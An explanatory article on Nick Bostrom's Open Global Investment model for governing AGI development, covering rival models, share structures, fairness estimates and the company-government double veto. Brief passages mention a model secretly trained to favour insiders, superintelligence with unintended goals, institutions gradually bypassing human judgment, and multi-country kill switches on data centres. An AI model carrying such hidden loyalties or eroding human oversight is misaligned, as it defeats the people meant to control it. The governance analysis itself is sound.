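# Nick Bostrom's Open Global Investment Model for Developing AGI

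## What Bostrom proposed, and what it is an alternative to

Open global investment (OGI) is a model for governing the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically useful intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, proposed it in July 2025. Under OGI, one or more companies build AGI, and people and governments anywhere in the world can buy shares in them. The host government, meaning the government of the country where a company is legally based, regulates the work and commits not to expropriate the company. Expropriation here means seizing the company or its value, whether openly or through punitive taxes or a forced sale.

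Bostrom's proposal concerns who should own and control the development of AGI. For most technologies, ordinary company law and regulation settle this question. But Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, is concerned with systems capable enough to transform the economy, the labour market and national security. The dangers he lists include extreme concentrations of power and an existential catastrophe from AI that people misuse or that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Several writers have concluded that such a consequential project needs a new institution, run by a state or a group of states. Bostrom suggests that an existing institution, the publicly traded company, is good enough.

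### The rival models

Bostrom compares OGI with three alternatives, each named after a historical precedent. One reader thought OGI meant letting companies do as they please. Bostrom replied that the models differ in the government's role. Under OGI, the government regulates the companies or partners with them, while under the alternatives it runs the project itself or hands it to an international body.

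In a "Manhattan project for AGI", named after the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, the United States government would own, fund and direct the project, probably in a race with a Chinese counterpart. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) quotes that recommendation and discusses the precautions such a project would need. Bostrom objects that a national project excludes everyone outside the country and that it would be part of the security state, where there is little oversight. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the original project, and Harry Truman, Franklin Roosevelt's vice president, learned of it after Roosevelt died.

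Several states would jointly run a "CERN for AGI", modelled on the European physics laboratory that operates the Large Hadron Collider. The members could be a group of Western allies or something closer to the whole world. Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, backed a €100 billion "CERN for AI" in July 2024, according to a news report cited in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which itself favours a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. Bostrom grants that a CERN would be fairer than a national project and perhaps easier for the great powers to accept. He worries mainly about secrecy. Leaks do little harm in fundamental physics, but an AGI laboratory would have to keep models from getting out before they were safe, while employing staff from many countries, some perhaps under diplomatic protection. He also doubts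 that it could move as fast as a company.

An "Intelsat for AGI" would be modeled on the intergovernmental consortium that built a global network of communications satellites. Member states held shares in Intelsat and voted roughly in proportion to their investment and their use of the system, though one chamber of its two-tier board gave each country a single vote. They expected and received a financial return. This model is the closest to OGI, which differs mainly in also allowing private people and firms to be owners. (Intelsat later became a private company, and its shares were publicly traded between 2013 and 2020.) Bostrom concedes that an official collaboration between governments may seem more legitimate than a corporation, and that member states could more easily shield their share of the profits from American tax.

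### Exclusive projects

None of these models on its own stops anyone else from building AGI. Intelsat, for example, faced competition from Intersputnik, set up by the Soviet Union and other socialist countries, and from several countries' national or regional satellites. A project becomes exclusive when its members forbid work on the most capable AI systems (frontier AI) outside it. Governments could add that ban to almost any of the models, regardless of who owns the project. A national project might become exclusive even without a formal ban, since *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* observes that a government monopoly of the necessary computing power could amount to a de facto one. The philosopher William MacAskill has sketched an exclusive project modelled on Intelsat in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026).

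The clearest case is an older proposal by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, for a single institution that alone in the world would have permission to develop advanced AI. A treaty would set it up, and its signatories would enforce a global moratorium on training runs (the computations that produce a model) above a fixed size, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps). Governments would order cloud-computing providers to block larger runs, and countries that stayed out or broke the rules would face export controls on AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment. The institution's researchers would work in a high-security facility cut off from the internet. They would first try to build provably safe systems as capable as existing ones, and would go further only if they succeeded. All members would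 share the benefits. Work on narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, could continue outside the institution as before.

Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on computing power works only while computing power tracks capability. As algorithms improve, smaller training runs produce stronger models, so the limit would have to fall over time. They set aside political feasibility, which for Bostrom is close to the main issue. He thinks the United States, China and other leading countries are very unlikely to all close their domestic efforts in favour of one joint project. He adds that if circumstances changed enough to make this possible, they might also make it possible for other countries to step back in favour of a company whose shares they could buy.

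### The elements of OGI

The abstract of Bostrom's paper lists five elements. AGI development would proceed within one or more corporations, in a setting that

(a) encourages wide international shareholding;

(b) reduces the risk of expropriation;

(c) strengthens the companies' internal governance;

(d) places them within a government-defined framework for responsible AI development, a public-private partnership, or both;

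(e) adds international agreements and other governance measures as far as these are desirable and feasible.

Worldwide shareholding and protection against seizure set OGI apart. Companies already have boards, and most people who write about AGI want some kind of regulation. The item on international agreements rules out very little.

Bostrom calls OGI an "ideal type" in the sociologist Max Weber's sense, a pure form that real arrangements match more or less closely. A company in which the government held a "golden share" with a veto over certain decisions would still count, though to a lower degree. Protection for investors is nearer to a strict requirement. Bostrom had said that OGI was neutral between countries, and one reader objected that it could hardly be, since property law in China is weaker and more arbitrary. Bostrom answered that a Chinese project would by definition be OGI only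 if foreign investors could reasonably rely on their rights there. On his account, weak law therefore makes a Chinese OGI less likely but not less desirable. The answer is consistent, but it makes the hardest condition part of the definition, so the model doesn't help a country that cannot meet that condition.

Bostrom had said that OGI was fully consistent with governments prohibiting profitable but harmful activities by AI companies, or offering prizes for socially useful ones. Another reader agreed that the definition allowed this, but pointed out that Bostrom also recommends OGI because it needs no massive public funding and suits the companies now in the lead. A version with heavy public spending and rules that those companies dislike would still be OGI, but it would have neither advantage. Bostrom replied that OGI permits public investment without requiring it, and that companies would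 mind a government shareholder less than nationalisation or closure. That is probably right, but it doesn't answer the reader's point that only some versions of OGI have these advantages.

### A worked example: AGI Corp

Bostrom illustrates the model with a version in which a single leading company has its legal home in the United States. He calls this version US-OGI-1, where "US-OGI" covers any version with American companies and "1" stands for one leading firm.

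In the first step, AGI Corp, Bostrom's name for the imagined company, either already has a stock market listing or sells shares to the public for the first time. It may be an ordinary corporation or a Delaware public benefit corporation, a legal form that gives directors more room to put a stated public mission ahead of profit. Individuals and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) from around the world buy shares. Governments that the US government might regard as strategic rivals may also buy them, perhaps up to a limit such as 20% for any one country. Some classes of share may carry more votes than others. Ideally, charities whose mission is to benefit all of humanity also acquire a significant portion.

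Cooperating governments then help AGI Corp reach AGI first and with a large lead. They give it subsidies, tax breaks and waivers from regulation, and hold back its competitors, for instance by restricting their access to advanced chips. This support lets the company raise money cheaply, which it can use to buy competitors and merge them into its own effort. The US government also agrees to waive antitrust enforcement. The company's charter goes beyond normal practice at a large American corporation. For example, its board might meet more often and have its own resources for internal oversight.

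AGI Corp remains subject to American law. The government can block a product it judges unsafe, halt work on more advanced models until the company meets safety and security standards, and require vetting of technical staff to counter espionage. But political leaders pledge at the outset, and periodically afterwards, not to nationalise the company or impose confiscatory taxes. The company also adopts legal structures and spreads its data centres across several countries to deter seizure.

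The government thus has two jobs. *Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025), a plain-language summary for aisafety.info, describes a framework that backs the companies' efforts to create AGI while enforcing safety rules on them. These jobs can conflict, because a government that has subsidised AGI Corp, cleared away its competitors and encouraged people around the world to invest in it has more to lose by halting its work than an ordinary regulator would. Bostrom describes the AGI Corp example as only half of the picture. He leaves out the other half, detailed regulation of the AI sector, because he thinks every model would need it.

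### One company or several

In OGI-N, the version with several competing companies, governments do not favour one firm and no firm sets out to absorb the others, but the rest of the example still applies. Bostrom takes no side between the two versions, because he thinks the choice depends on what sort of technology AGI is. If it is like other general-purpose technologies, competition should bring faster progress and a better deal for consumers, and investors unsure which company will win can buy shares in all the plausible contenders. But AGI may carry a risk of misaligned superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability with goals its makers did not intend. The leading developer may then need to pause and test its safeguards, and this is harder when competitors are close behind. Competition also weakens a company's restraint, since another firm may sell whatever it declines to offer.

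Because Bostrom is neutral between OGI-N and OGI-1, the name OGI covers two rather different proposals. OGI-N would require modest changes to the current industry, while under OGI-1 a government would choose one company to favor, hamper the others and suspend antitrust law. That is a large intervention, so Bostrom's description of OGI as close to present practice fits OGI-1 poorly.

### Why Bostrom favours the model

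Bostrom gives three motives. First, he wants to rely on established law, because courts and investors have long experience with property rights, which may hold up better under strain than a scheme designed specially for AGI. Second, he wants to spread ownership, especially among powerful people and states. Politicians and capital owners who held shares would have personal reasons to oppose a seizure, and a rival country that could buy part of the first AGI would have an alternative to hostility and perhaps a little less reason to race. The gains would also reach somewhat more people. Third, he wants a plan that those now in power might accept and could carry out soon, in case AGI arrives before diplomats can negotiate a treaty.

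Bostrom does not claim that OGI is the fairest arrangement imaginable. He accepts that a project under an idealised United Nations might include more people, but argues that such a body is unlikely ever to exist and might be too slow to compete if it did.

### Versions of the paper and its limits

Bostrom published version 1.0 on 10 July 2025 and revised the paper in August. Ben Pace republished version 1.11 on the discussion forum LessWrong on 27 August. That version includes an appendix on legal foundations, which compares American property rights with international agreements as a basis for foreign participation. LessWrong then "curated" the post, which means the forum recommended it to a wider readership. A Chinese translation by Xiaohu Zhu, Bostrom's *开放式全球投资作为AGI的治理模式* (2025), followed in October and uses version 1.10. No version after 1.11 seems to have appeared.

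In his preamble for LessWrong, Bostrom described OGI as "basically the status quo", then corrected himself to say that the status quo is an imperfect and partial approximation to it. The model can therefore be used to argue against moves away from present arrangements, such as nationalisation, and this is perhaps its more important use in his view. He was writing about the industry of June 2025, when Alphabet and Meta were publicly listed but controlled by small groups, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private. The status quo has since moved closer to the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, noted Anthropic's stock market flotation on 19 November 2026. Three weeks earlier Caldecott (2026), in *What do investors believe about AI?*, had predicted that the flotation would give many more investors a direct stake in a leading developer, and had calculated that seven listed companies with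 large AI interests already made up about a fifth of the MSCI World share index. A flotation does not by itself protect shareholders from a government.

Bostrom intends OGI mainly for the period before full superintelligence. After that, he thinks, governance may need fundamental change, and decision-makers may have superintelligent advisers to help. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* doubted that OGI would be temporary, because the most valuable company in history could defend its structure against almost any reform. Bostrom partly concedes the premise in his paper, where he lists shaping the initial conditions for whatever comes next among the reasons OGI matters.

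The paper does not argue that anyone should build AGI. Bostrom told one critic that somebody who wants to stop AGI completely should presumably look elsewhere, and he has said more than once that he holds the proposal without great conviction and could easily come to prefer another. He discussed timing in a separate paper, whose abstract appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). There he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He judges outcomes by how they affect particular people, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of his assumptions, it is best to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it in full. AGI Corp would find it easier to pause in this way than would one of several companies in close competition.

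## Who would own the shares and hold the votes

A share usually carries a claim on a company's profits and a vote on how it is run. Bostrom's case for worldwide investment relies on both, since he wants outsiders to gain from AGI and to have some say over it. But a company can separate the two by issuing classes of shares with different numbers of votes, as AGI Corp does in his example.

### Three classes of share

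Bostrom gives AGI Corp three classes of shares, all of which entitle their holders to part of the profits. A class A share has one vote, a class B share 10 and a class C share 1,000. Anyone in the world might be able to buy class A. The company might sell classes B and C only to citizens of countries that have agreed to a framework for responsible AI, and it could allot class C to key parties as founder shares. The United States could also offer other countries the right to buy class C in return for help restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment.

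Bostrom expects most people in poor countries to have very little influence as individual investors. He suggests that governments, sovereign wealth funds, charities and religious organisations could buy shares on their behalf and decide democratically how to vote them. He would also like states and pension funds to own part of the company, because a public that felt left out might resent it.

The vote numbers are only an illustration, and Bostrom adds that both profits and votes should ideally be spread widely. He does not say how many shares each class would have, although the division of votes depends heavily on this. If class A made up 90% of the shares, class B 9% and class C 1%, every 100 shares would carry the following votes.

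| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Votes | Proportion of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1 | 90 | 7.6% |
| B | 9 | 10 | 90 | 7.6% |
| C | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 84.7% |

The holders of class C would receive 1% of the profits and cast about 85% of the votes. Someone who owned 60% of class C, or 0.6% of the company, could outvote everyone else combined. Bostrom's illustrative limit of 20% for any one country would do little to prevent this if it applied to shares. A government could buy all of class C and control the company while owning only 1% of it, far below the limit. If it instead bought a fifth of the company in class A, it would have 1.7% of the votes.

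Even where every share has one vote, a few institutions cast many of the votes. Bostrom notes that three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the voting rights in the large American companies of the S&P 500. He compares them to elected representatives, who also decide on behalf of many others. The comparison is loose because savers, unlike voters, count in proportion to their wealth.

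### How AI companies have listed since 2025

In June 2025, Bostrom thought large investors from countries friendly to the United States could probably negotiate stakes in the private developers. Everyone else could get diluted exposure through listed companies that had invested in the developers, such as SoftBank. He said the developers stayed private because a listing would reveal their plans to competitors, expose them to activist investors and weaken the founders' control. The cost of compliance, perhaps $100 million a year, hardly mattered to them. One remedy he proposed was to issue several classes of share. Two leading developers have since listed with multiple share classes.

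Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which had recently merged with his AI company xAI, raised $75 billion in its initial public offering in June 2026 (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*). SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, describes class A shares with one vote each and class B shares with ten. Class B shareholders also elect a majority of the board. Musk holds enough of both classes to control the outcome of shareholder votes.

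Anthropic followed in November with a record $81.3 billion offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists five classes of shares, three of which earn no profits.

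| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | Yes | One a share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | On certain limited matters |

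The founders can decide the general vote, which fills three of the seven board seats, with their single class F share. The trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company and appoint their own successors, fills the other four. Anthropic warns in its filing that class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to largely run the company as long as enough of them stay, and points out that they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

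The founders' share of the votes far exceeds their share of the profits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder owns about 240 million class A shares, and that Anthropic placed 846.8 million class N shares, about 5% of its stock, in a Public Benefit Fund. Those figures imply that the seven founders together own about a tenth of the company. The fund resembles the charitable shareholders Bostrom hoped for, except that its shares have no vote. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Amazon owns 14.6% and Google 13.4%. They have no general vote either, and neither do the other companies that bought shares privately alongside the public offering, including Nvidia, Microsoft and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

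Foreign governments can buy class A shares on the open market. A government that bought a fifth of them would have about 10% of the general vote and could not elect any director against the founders' wishes. It is unclear how much foreign state funds hold in the leading developers.

OpenAI is preparing to list as well. It filed confidential paperwork in June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In August its finance chief told staff that it would go public in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). OpenAI is a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, so if that arrangement survives the listing, its public shareholders will not control it either.

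These listings have brought the industry closer to Bostrom's model in sharing profits, but they have done little to spread control. One argument for leaving control with founders is that they can ignore outside shareholders, who might punish a company for giving up revenue for safety. Bostrom imagines an executive trying to explain to Wall Street why the company had forgone billions because its AI models might be conscious. But this argument depends on trusting the founders, and it leaves foreign investors without a say.

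### The fairness argument

Bostrom mainly compares the fairness of OGI with that of a project run by the United States government. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so a national project would exclude the other 95.8% from ownership and influence. It would also exclude 74% of the world economy, or 85% after adjusting for price differences between countries. Under OGI, anyone with enough money and access to a broker could buy shares, and many more people would own them indirectly through pension funds.

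He supports this with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone holds the same amount, to almost 1, when one person holds everything. It is calculated from the Lorenz curve, which shows the fraction of the total held by each fraction of the population, counting up from those who hold least. If *B* is the area under the curve, the Gini coefficient is 1 − 2*B*.

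For the national project, Bostrom assumes that all Americans have equal stakes and nobody else has any. The curve then stays at zero for the first 95.8% of humanity and rises in a straight line to 1 over the last 4.2%. The area under it is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, so *B* is 0.021 and the coefficient, 1 − 2*B*, is about 0.96. World wealth is less unequal, at about 0.89. No standard database gives a precise figure for stocks, so Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92, reasoning that financial assets are more concentrated than wealth as a whole. In the United States, the richest 1% own 54% of publicly traded shares but only about 35% of all wealth.

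Open investment therefore scores better, though not by much in absolute terms. The same calculation would give a coefficient of 0.91 if 9% of humanity held equal stakes and everybody else had nothing. Bostrom thinks the true gap is wider because governments would tax the profits and spend some of the money on people who own no shares, and because competition under OGI-N would pass part of the gains to customers. He also regards equal influence for every American as a generous assumption about a project that the security state might run.

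The argument's weak point is that it uses world stock ownership as a stand-in for ownership of AGI Corp. Founders and early backers may own far more of one young company than rich people own of the stock market as a whole. If a tiny group holds a fraction *f* of the company, and the rest is as unequal as Bostrom's middle estimate for stocks, the coefficient becomes *f* + (1 − *f*) × 0.91. This exceeds the national project's 0.958 only when the group holds more than about 53%. Anthropic's founders, with a tenth of the profits, would raise it only to 0.92, so this objection does not overturn the argument about money.

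It does much worse on votes. If a few founders held all of class C in the worked example, the coefficient for voting power would be about 0.99. For Anthropic's general vote, counting only the founders' 50.1%, it would be about 0.955, almost the same as for the national project. Bostrom draws a single conclusion about "financial gains and influence", but with voting structures like these it holds only for financial gains. Ordinary Americans would not really share equal control of a national project either, so the two models may differ little in how widely they spread influence.

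Bostrom gives no Gini coefficient for an AGI project modeled on CERN or Intelsat. If the members' citizens held equal stakes, his method would give 1 minus the members' share of world population. A club of countries with an eighth of the world's people would score 0.875, which is more equal than his estimate for stocks. A project on the Intelsat pattern would probably be less equal, because richer members would invest more and receive more. The Gini comparison therefore supports OGI only against a national project. To argue for OGI over an international project, Bostrom has to rely on his view that governments are unlikely to create one in time.

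### Legitimacy and tax

Bostrom concedes that an organization like Intelsat may seem more legitimate than a company. This applies most when the company is based in another country. The share structures of 2026 strengthen the point, since a state that buys Anthropic's class A shares joins a minority that the founders can outvote, while every member of Intelsat had an equal vote in one chamber of its board. Forethought, which has sketched a project modelled on Intelsat, sees much of the benefit in making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship.

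Bostrom also concedes that, by default, a company's taxes go mainly to the country where it is incorporated. This makes US-OGI attractive to the United States, but it gives other countries a reason to prefer a joint project whose profits the United States does not tax. The United States could offer tax concessions to foreign investors in AGI Corp, but Bostrom thinks other governments would be more likely to win them for a joint project modelled on Intelsat. His concession also weakens the part of his fairness argument that relies on taxes to spread the gains to people without shares, because most of the revenue would go to the American government, which would presumably spend most of it on Americans.

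### The windfall to founders and early investors

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, objected on LessWrong that OGI rewards the wrong people. He had declined to invest in Anthropic's first funding round, which valued the company at $1 billion, because he did not want to contribute to existential risk or signal that starting another AI laboratory was a good idea. He believes that founders and early investors in AGI companies have made a catastrophe more likely. He thinks that confirming their ownership and letting them sell to the rest of the world at a high price would be unfair and create a bad incentive. He also criticised the paper for not discussing this.

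The sums have grown since Bostrom wrote. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.4 trillion at November's offer price of $83 a share, though later share issues would have diluted any stake from the first round.

Bostrom replied that the present economy rarely ties financial rewards to a person's effect on existential risk, and asked whether AI should be an exception. By default, he would oppose confiscating the gains of people who invested time or money under the existing rules. If they acted badly, moral blame may be a better response, although he observes that prevailing norms favour working on more advanced AI. Governments could still tax the gains more heavily, and he suggests, as an example, an extra 10% on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion or 1% of GDP. Rates close to 100% would amount to confiscation and be incompatible with OGI.

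The reply has some force against taking away what people already own. But Dai was also worried about incentives, and a government that promised not to confiscate future gains would strengthen the incentive he objects to. The suggested tax would not weaken that incentive much. Each of Anthropic's founders held shares worth about $20 billion at the offer price, a fiftieth of the trillion-dollar threshold, though Bostrom meant his figures only as examples. Another reader proposed making AI companies legally liable for near misses and requiring them to carry insurance. These measures would address risk more directly than a tax on wealth, and the OGI model does not rule them out.

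Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which partly addresses the complaint about money but not the one about influence. Lichtenberg points out that each founder can give away 98% of their shares and still keep a say over the class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote. The class F share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders belong to the company that holds it.

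### Whether shares would still bring influence

Bostrom considers, but does not rely on, an argument that wide shareholding might hardly matter. If AGI led to astronomical wealth, even a minute or indirect stake could satisfy almost any material need, and a single generous owner could provide for everyone by giving away 0.1% of a fortune measured in galaxies. But that wealth might not come, generous people might change, and some of what people want, such as status, depends on having more than others. A visible stake might also reassure people during the transition in a way that promises of vast future wealth would not.

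A more serious doubt is whether legal ownership would still bring influence once AI systems did most of the work. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that institutions will come to treat human judgment as a slow and costly step and increasingly bypass it. People would then lose the expertise they need to challenge automated decisions, and would keep their votes and formal authority without making the real decisions. Sahoo writes about institutions in general, not shareholders. The argument is supported by simulations, so the forecast that this would take a few decades depends on the model's assumptions. But the mechanism would apply readily to a company whose directors approved plans that only its AI systems understood. It would also apply to a ministry or an international agency, so it gives no reason to prefer the rival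 models.

Shareholders could lose influence much sooner if the builders of a superintelligence shaped it to favour themselves over everyone else, including the other shareholders, as one of Bostrom's readers worried. Bostrom answered that officials and the heads of charities also abuse their positions, and that critics would need to show that companies are worse. That is a fair demand, but owning shares would not protect outside investors from such abuse. They would need someone with the power to inspect the company and stop it, which in Bostrom's model is chiefly the host government.

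## How power is divided between the company and its host government

Under OGI, both the company and the host government can stop a step in AGI development. The company can decline to build or release a system it considers too risky, and the government can forbid one that fails its standards. Bostrom calls this a double veto. In a Manhattan-style project, only the government has to agree.

Bostrom thinks a power grab is less likely when the company and its host government each hold a veto. AGI could automate intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and much military work, which might let a leader stage a coup with little human help. In a national project, that leader could also command the developers. A company has its own directors and shareholders, and it operates in civil society, where he expects more openness and firmer legal limits than inside the security state.

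A second veto helps more when the company and the government make different mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that each would approve one dangerous step in five. If their mistakes are independent, only one dangerous step in 25 gets past both. If they always make the same mistakes, one in five still gets through, as it would without the company's veto. A company and a government that share staff, information and interests will tend to make the same mistakes.

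Either side's veto stops only the steps that need its permission. Company insiders could use a system for their own ends without telling officials, and officials could force the company to cooperate. OGI gives each side a check on the other, but it puts AGI within reach of two groups instead of one. How well these checks work depends largely on how much of the company's work officials can see and how firmly the company can refuse their demands.

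### Insiders and the profit motive

One of Bostrom's readers on LessWrong argued that the people who direct a company often benefit disproportionately from it, in influence as well as money. The reader's example was xAI, which had biased its chatbot Grok towards the Republican Party, presumably to influence users. The reader also thought that the pursuit of profit corrupts, and that companies may select unscrupulous people, persuade others to do harmful work or pressure those who object, as in the tobacco and fossil fuel industries and more recently in cryptocurrency and online gambling.

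After Bostrom pointed out that officials do the same, the reader asked whether measures of corruption could show which sector is worse. Bostrom doubted it. He thought the answer might depend on how much one trusts the particular people likely to lead AI companies, compared with those who would run a government programme in the United States or China. If so, there is no general answer, because the people in charge will change. The double veto is a better reply because nobody has to know in advance which side will behave worse.

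Dividing power between the company and its host government would do little against a model that insiders had secretly trained to favour them, because neither the directors nor the officials would know there was anything to veto. A government laboratory would face the same danger, and one fewer outside body would be looking for it.

### The defence-contractor comparison

Once AGI mattered for national security, the host government would want access to the most capable systems. Bostrom argues that it could get this access without owning the company. Private firms such as Lockheed Martin, RTX, Boeing and Northrop Grumman make most advanced American weapons. The government typically owns none of their shares, but it controls them more closely than it does most other businesses. The table lists its main tools of control and their likely effect on an AGI company.

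| Tool | What the government can do with it | Likely effect under OGI |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | Shape products as the main buyer | Weaker, because AI companies have many other customers |
| Security clearances | Decide who may do sensitive work | Officials gain a say over key staff |
| Arms export rules | Control what technology and information foreigners receive | Foreign shareholders learn less about the company |
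| Defense Contract Management Agency | Place staff in factories to check production and compliance | A precedent for officials inside an AI company |
| Defense Production Act | Make firms disclose capabilities and put government orders first, in extreme cases at controlled prices | The company finds it harder to refuse |
| Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States | Block foreign stakes, or limit their size, votes and access to information | Conflicts with open foreign investment |

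These tools give the host government a strong veto and leave the company with a weaker one. A firm that must accept priority orders cannot simply refuse to supply the government, but it is unclear whether officials could use the Defense Production Act to demand a model without its safety restrictions.

Bostrom wants strategic rivals to buy voting shares, but the US committee that reviews foreign investment exists largely to keep such buyers from gaining influence over sensitive firms. He accepts that investors from countries under sanctions or on bad terms with the United States may need special waivers.

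Defence contractors have mostly avoided expropriation by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading their factories across politically important districts. AGI companies could try the same, but Bostrom thinks they may be easier targets. They would employ few people relative to their value, the public might blame them for mass unemployment, and very rapid AI progress could bring them enormous profits. He expects them to need the support of a wide range of influential shareholders.

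### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, an American company, tried to use its veto by refusing to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. After months of negotiation failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with it, and President Donald Trump imposed a government-wide ban.

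The courts disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations. According to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, she found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against the company. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

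In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the judges also thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude's design to block work officials considered authorised. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work.

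The government did not force Anthropic to drop its restrictions, so in that sense the veto held. But Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and a weaker firm might have given in. The refusal also covered only Anthropic's own models, and under OGI-N the Pentagon can look for a competitor willing to accept its terms. Under OGI-1 there would be no competitor to turn to, so the company's refusal would matter far more and the government would have a much stronger motive to override it.

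### Officials inside the company

The government's veto also has a weakness, because officials need time to draft, check and adopt a rule. Bostrom expects them to fall behind if AI passes quickly through the human range of ability. He compares this to a military campaign, which commanders must run by judgement because regulations cannot cover every situation. The faster AI develops, the more the outcome would depend on the values and competence of a few people in key posts.

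Bostrom concludes that effective oversight may require unusually close contact between the company and the government. The company could meet regularly with a task force of technical experts and senior officials, joined by congressional leaders and the president when the stakes were high. The government could also place representatives inside the company or set up a board to monitor it continuously. At the extreme, the two could form a public-private partnership.

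Officials on site could catch a dangerous plan that an ordinary regulator would discover too late. But people who work together every day can develop the same blind spots or collude. If only a small circle of executives and officials had clearance to know what was happening, OGI would begin to resemble the secret national project that Bostrom wants to avoid. Inspectors who answered to Congress as well as to the president would reduce that danger.

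### Protections against seizure

The more deeply the government is involved, the more reassurance investors will need that it won't seize the company. Bostrom wants investors to have this reassurance in advance, especially those in rival countries, because a rival that expects to lose its stake has little reason to slow its own project.

The AGI Corp example already includes two protections, political pledges and data centres abroad. Bostrom would ideally back the pledges with laws and treaties. If the United States broke them, other governments could seize the company's assets on their own territory. The company can also lobby against nationalisation, keep copies of its models abroad, and put some of its intellectual property in overseas holding companies, borrowing methods that oil and mining firms use in unstable countries.

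Keeping assets abroad may deter a seizure less than Bostrom hopes. A copy of a model works as well as the original, so a government that seized the copy at home would still have the AGI, though it would lose some computing power. Each extra site also gives spies another chance to steal the model. Bostrom doubts that a CERN for AGI could prevent such theft, and OGI would face some of the same risk if it had data centres in several countries.

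Bostrom expects influential American shareholders to provide some protection against seizure by the government. He compares this to how multinationals building expensive projects in countries with weak law sometimes bring in prominent local families as co-investors. But the American shareholders would have less reason to oppose a seizure aimed only at foreigners, which might even increase their own stakes, unless they feared that their property would be next.

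Bostrom suggests letting other countries act together to shut down the data centres. Each of *M* countries would hold a cryptographic key and use it to send signed messages at regular intervals. The centres would run only while they received messages from at least *N* countries in each interval, so any *M* − *N* + 1 countries could halt them by withholding their messages.

Suppose there are nine countries and the centres need messages from four of them to keep running. It would then take six countries to stop the work, because if only five withheld their messages, the other four could keep the centres running. Those six, a two-thirds majority, could halt the centres until the host respects their rights, as in Bostrom's own example. Any one country could stop the centres if all nine messages were needed, while all nine would have to act together if only one were needed. With a threshold of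 four, the United States could defeat the veto by keeping four of the nine on its side.

The mechanism conflicts with the host's own security. A government that relied on AGI for its defence would be letting foreign states turn it off, perhaps during a crisis in which several of them opposed it. The appeals court in Washington has already accepted the risk of a shutdown as a reason to exclude an American company from military work, and a switch in foreign hands would presumably worry the Pentagon more. The host would also have physical control of the centres on its soil. It might disable the switch, or copy the model to machines that lacked one, so the protection depends on hardware that the host cannot tamper with. (William MacAskill's sketch of an international project includes kill switches too.)

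### Property law and treaties

In his appendix on law, Bostrom argues that American property law may protect foreigners better than agreements with the American government. One of his examples is the atomic bomb. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill made the Quebec Agreement in 1943 and a further agreement at Hyde Park in 1944. They promised to continue full cooperation on atomic energy after the war unless both sides agreed to end it. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from the technology it had helped to develop. Britain then built its own bomb at great expense.

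A treaty ratified by the Senate offers somewhat more assurance. But when a treaty and a statute conflict, American courts apply the later one. Congress can therefore override a treaty with a new law, and the other country has no remedy in those courts. Some treaties also need further legislation before American courts will enforce them.

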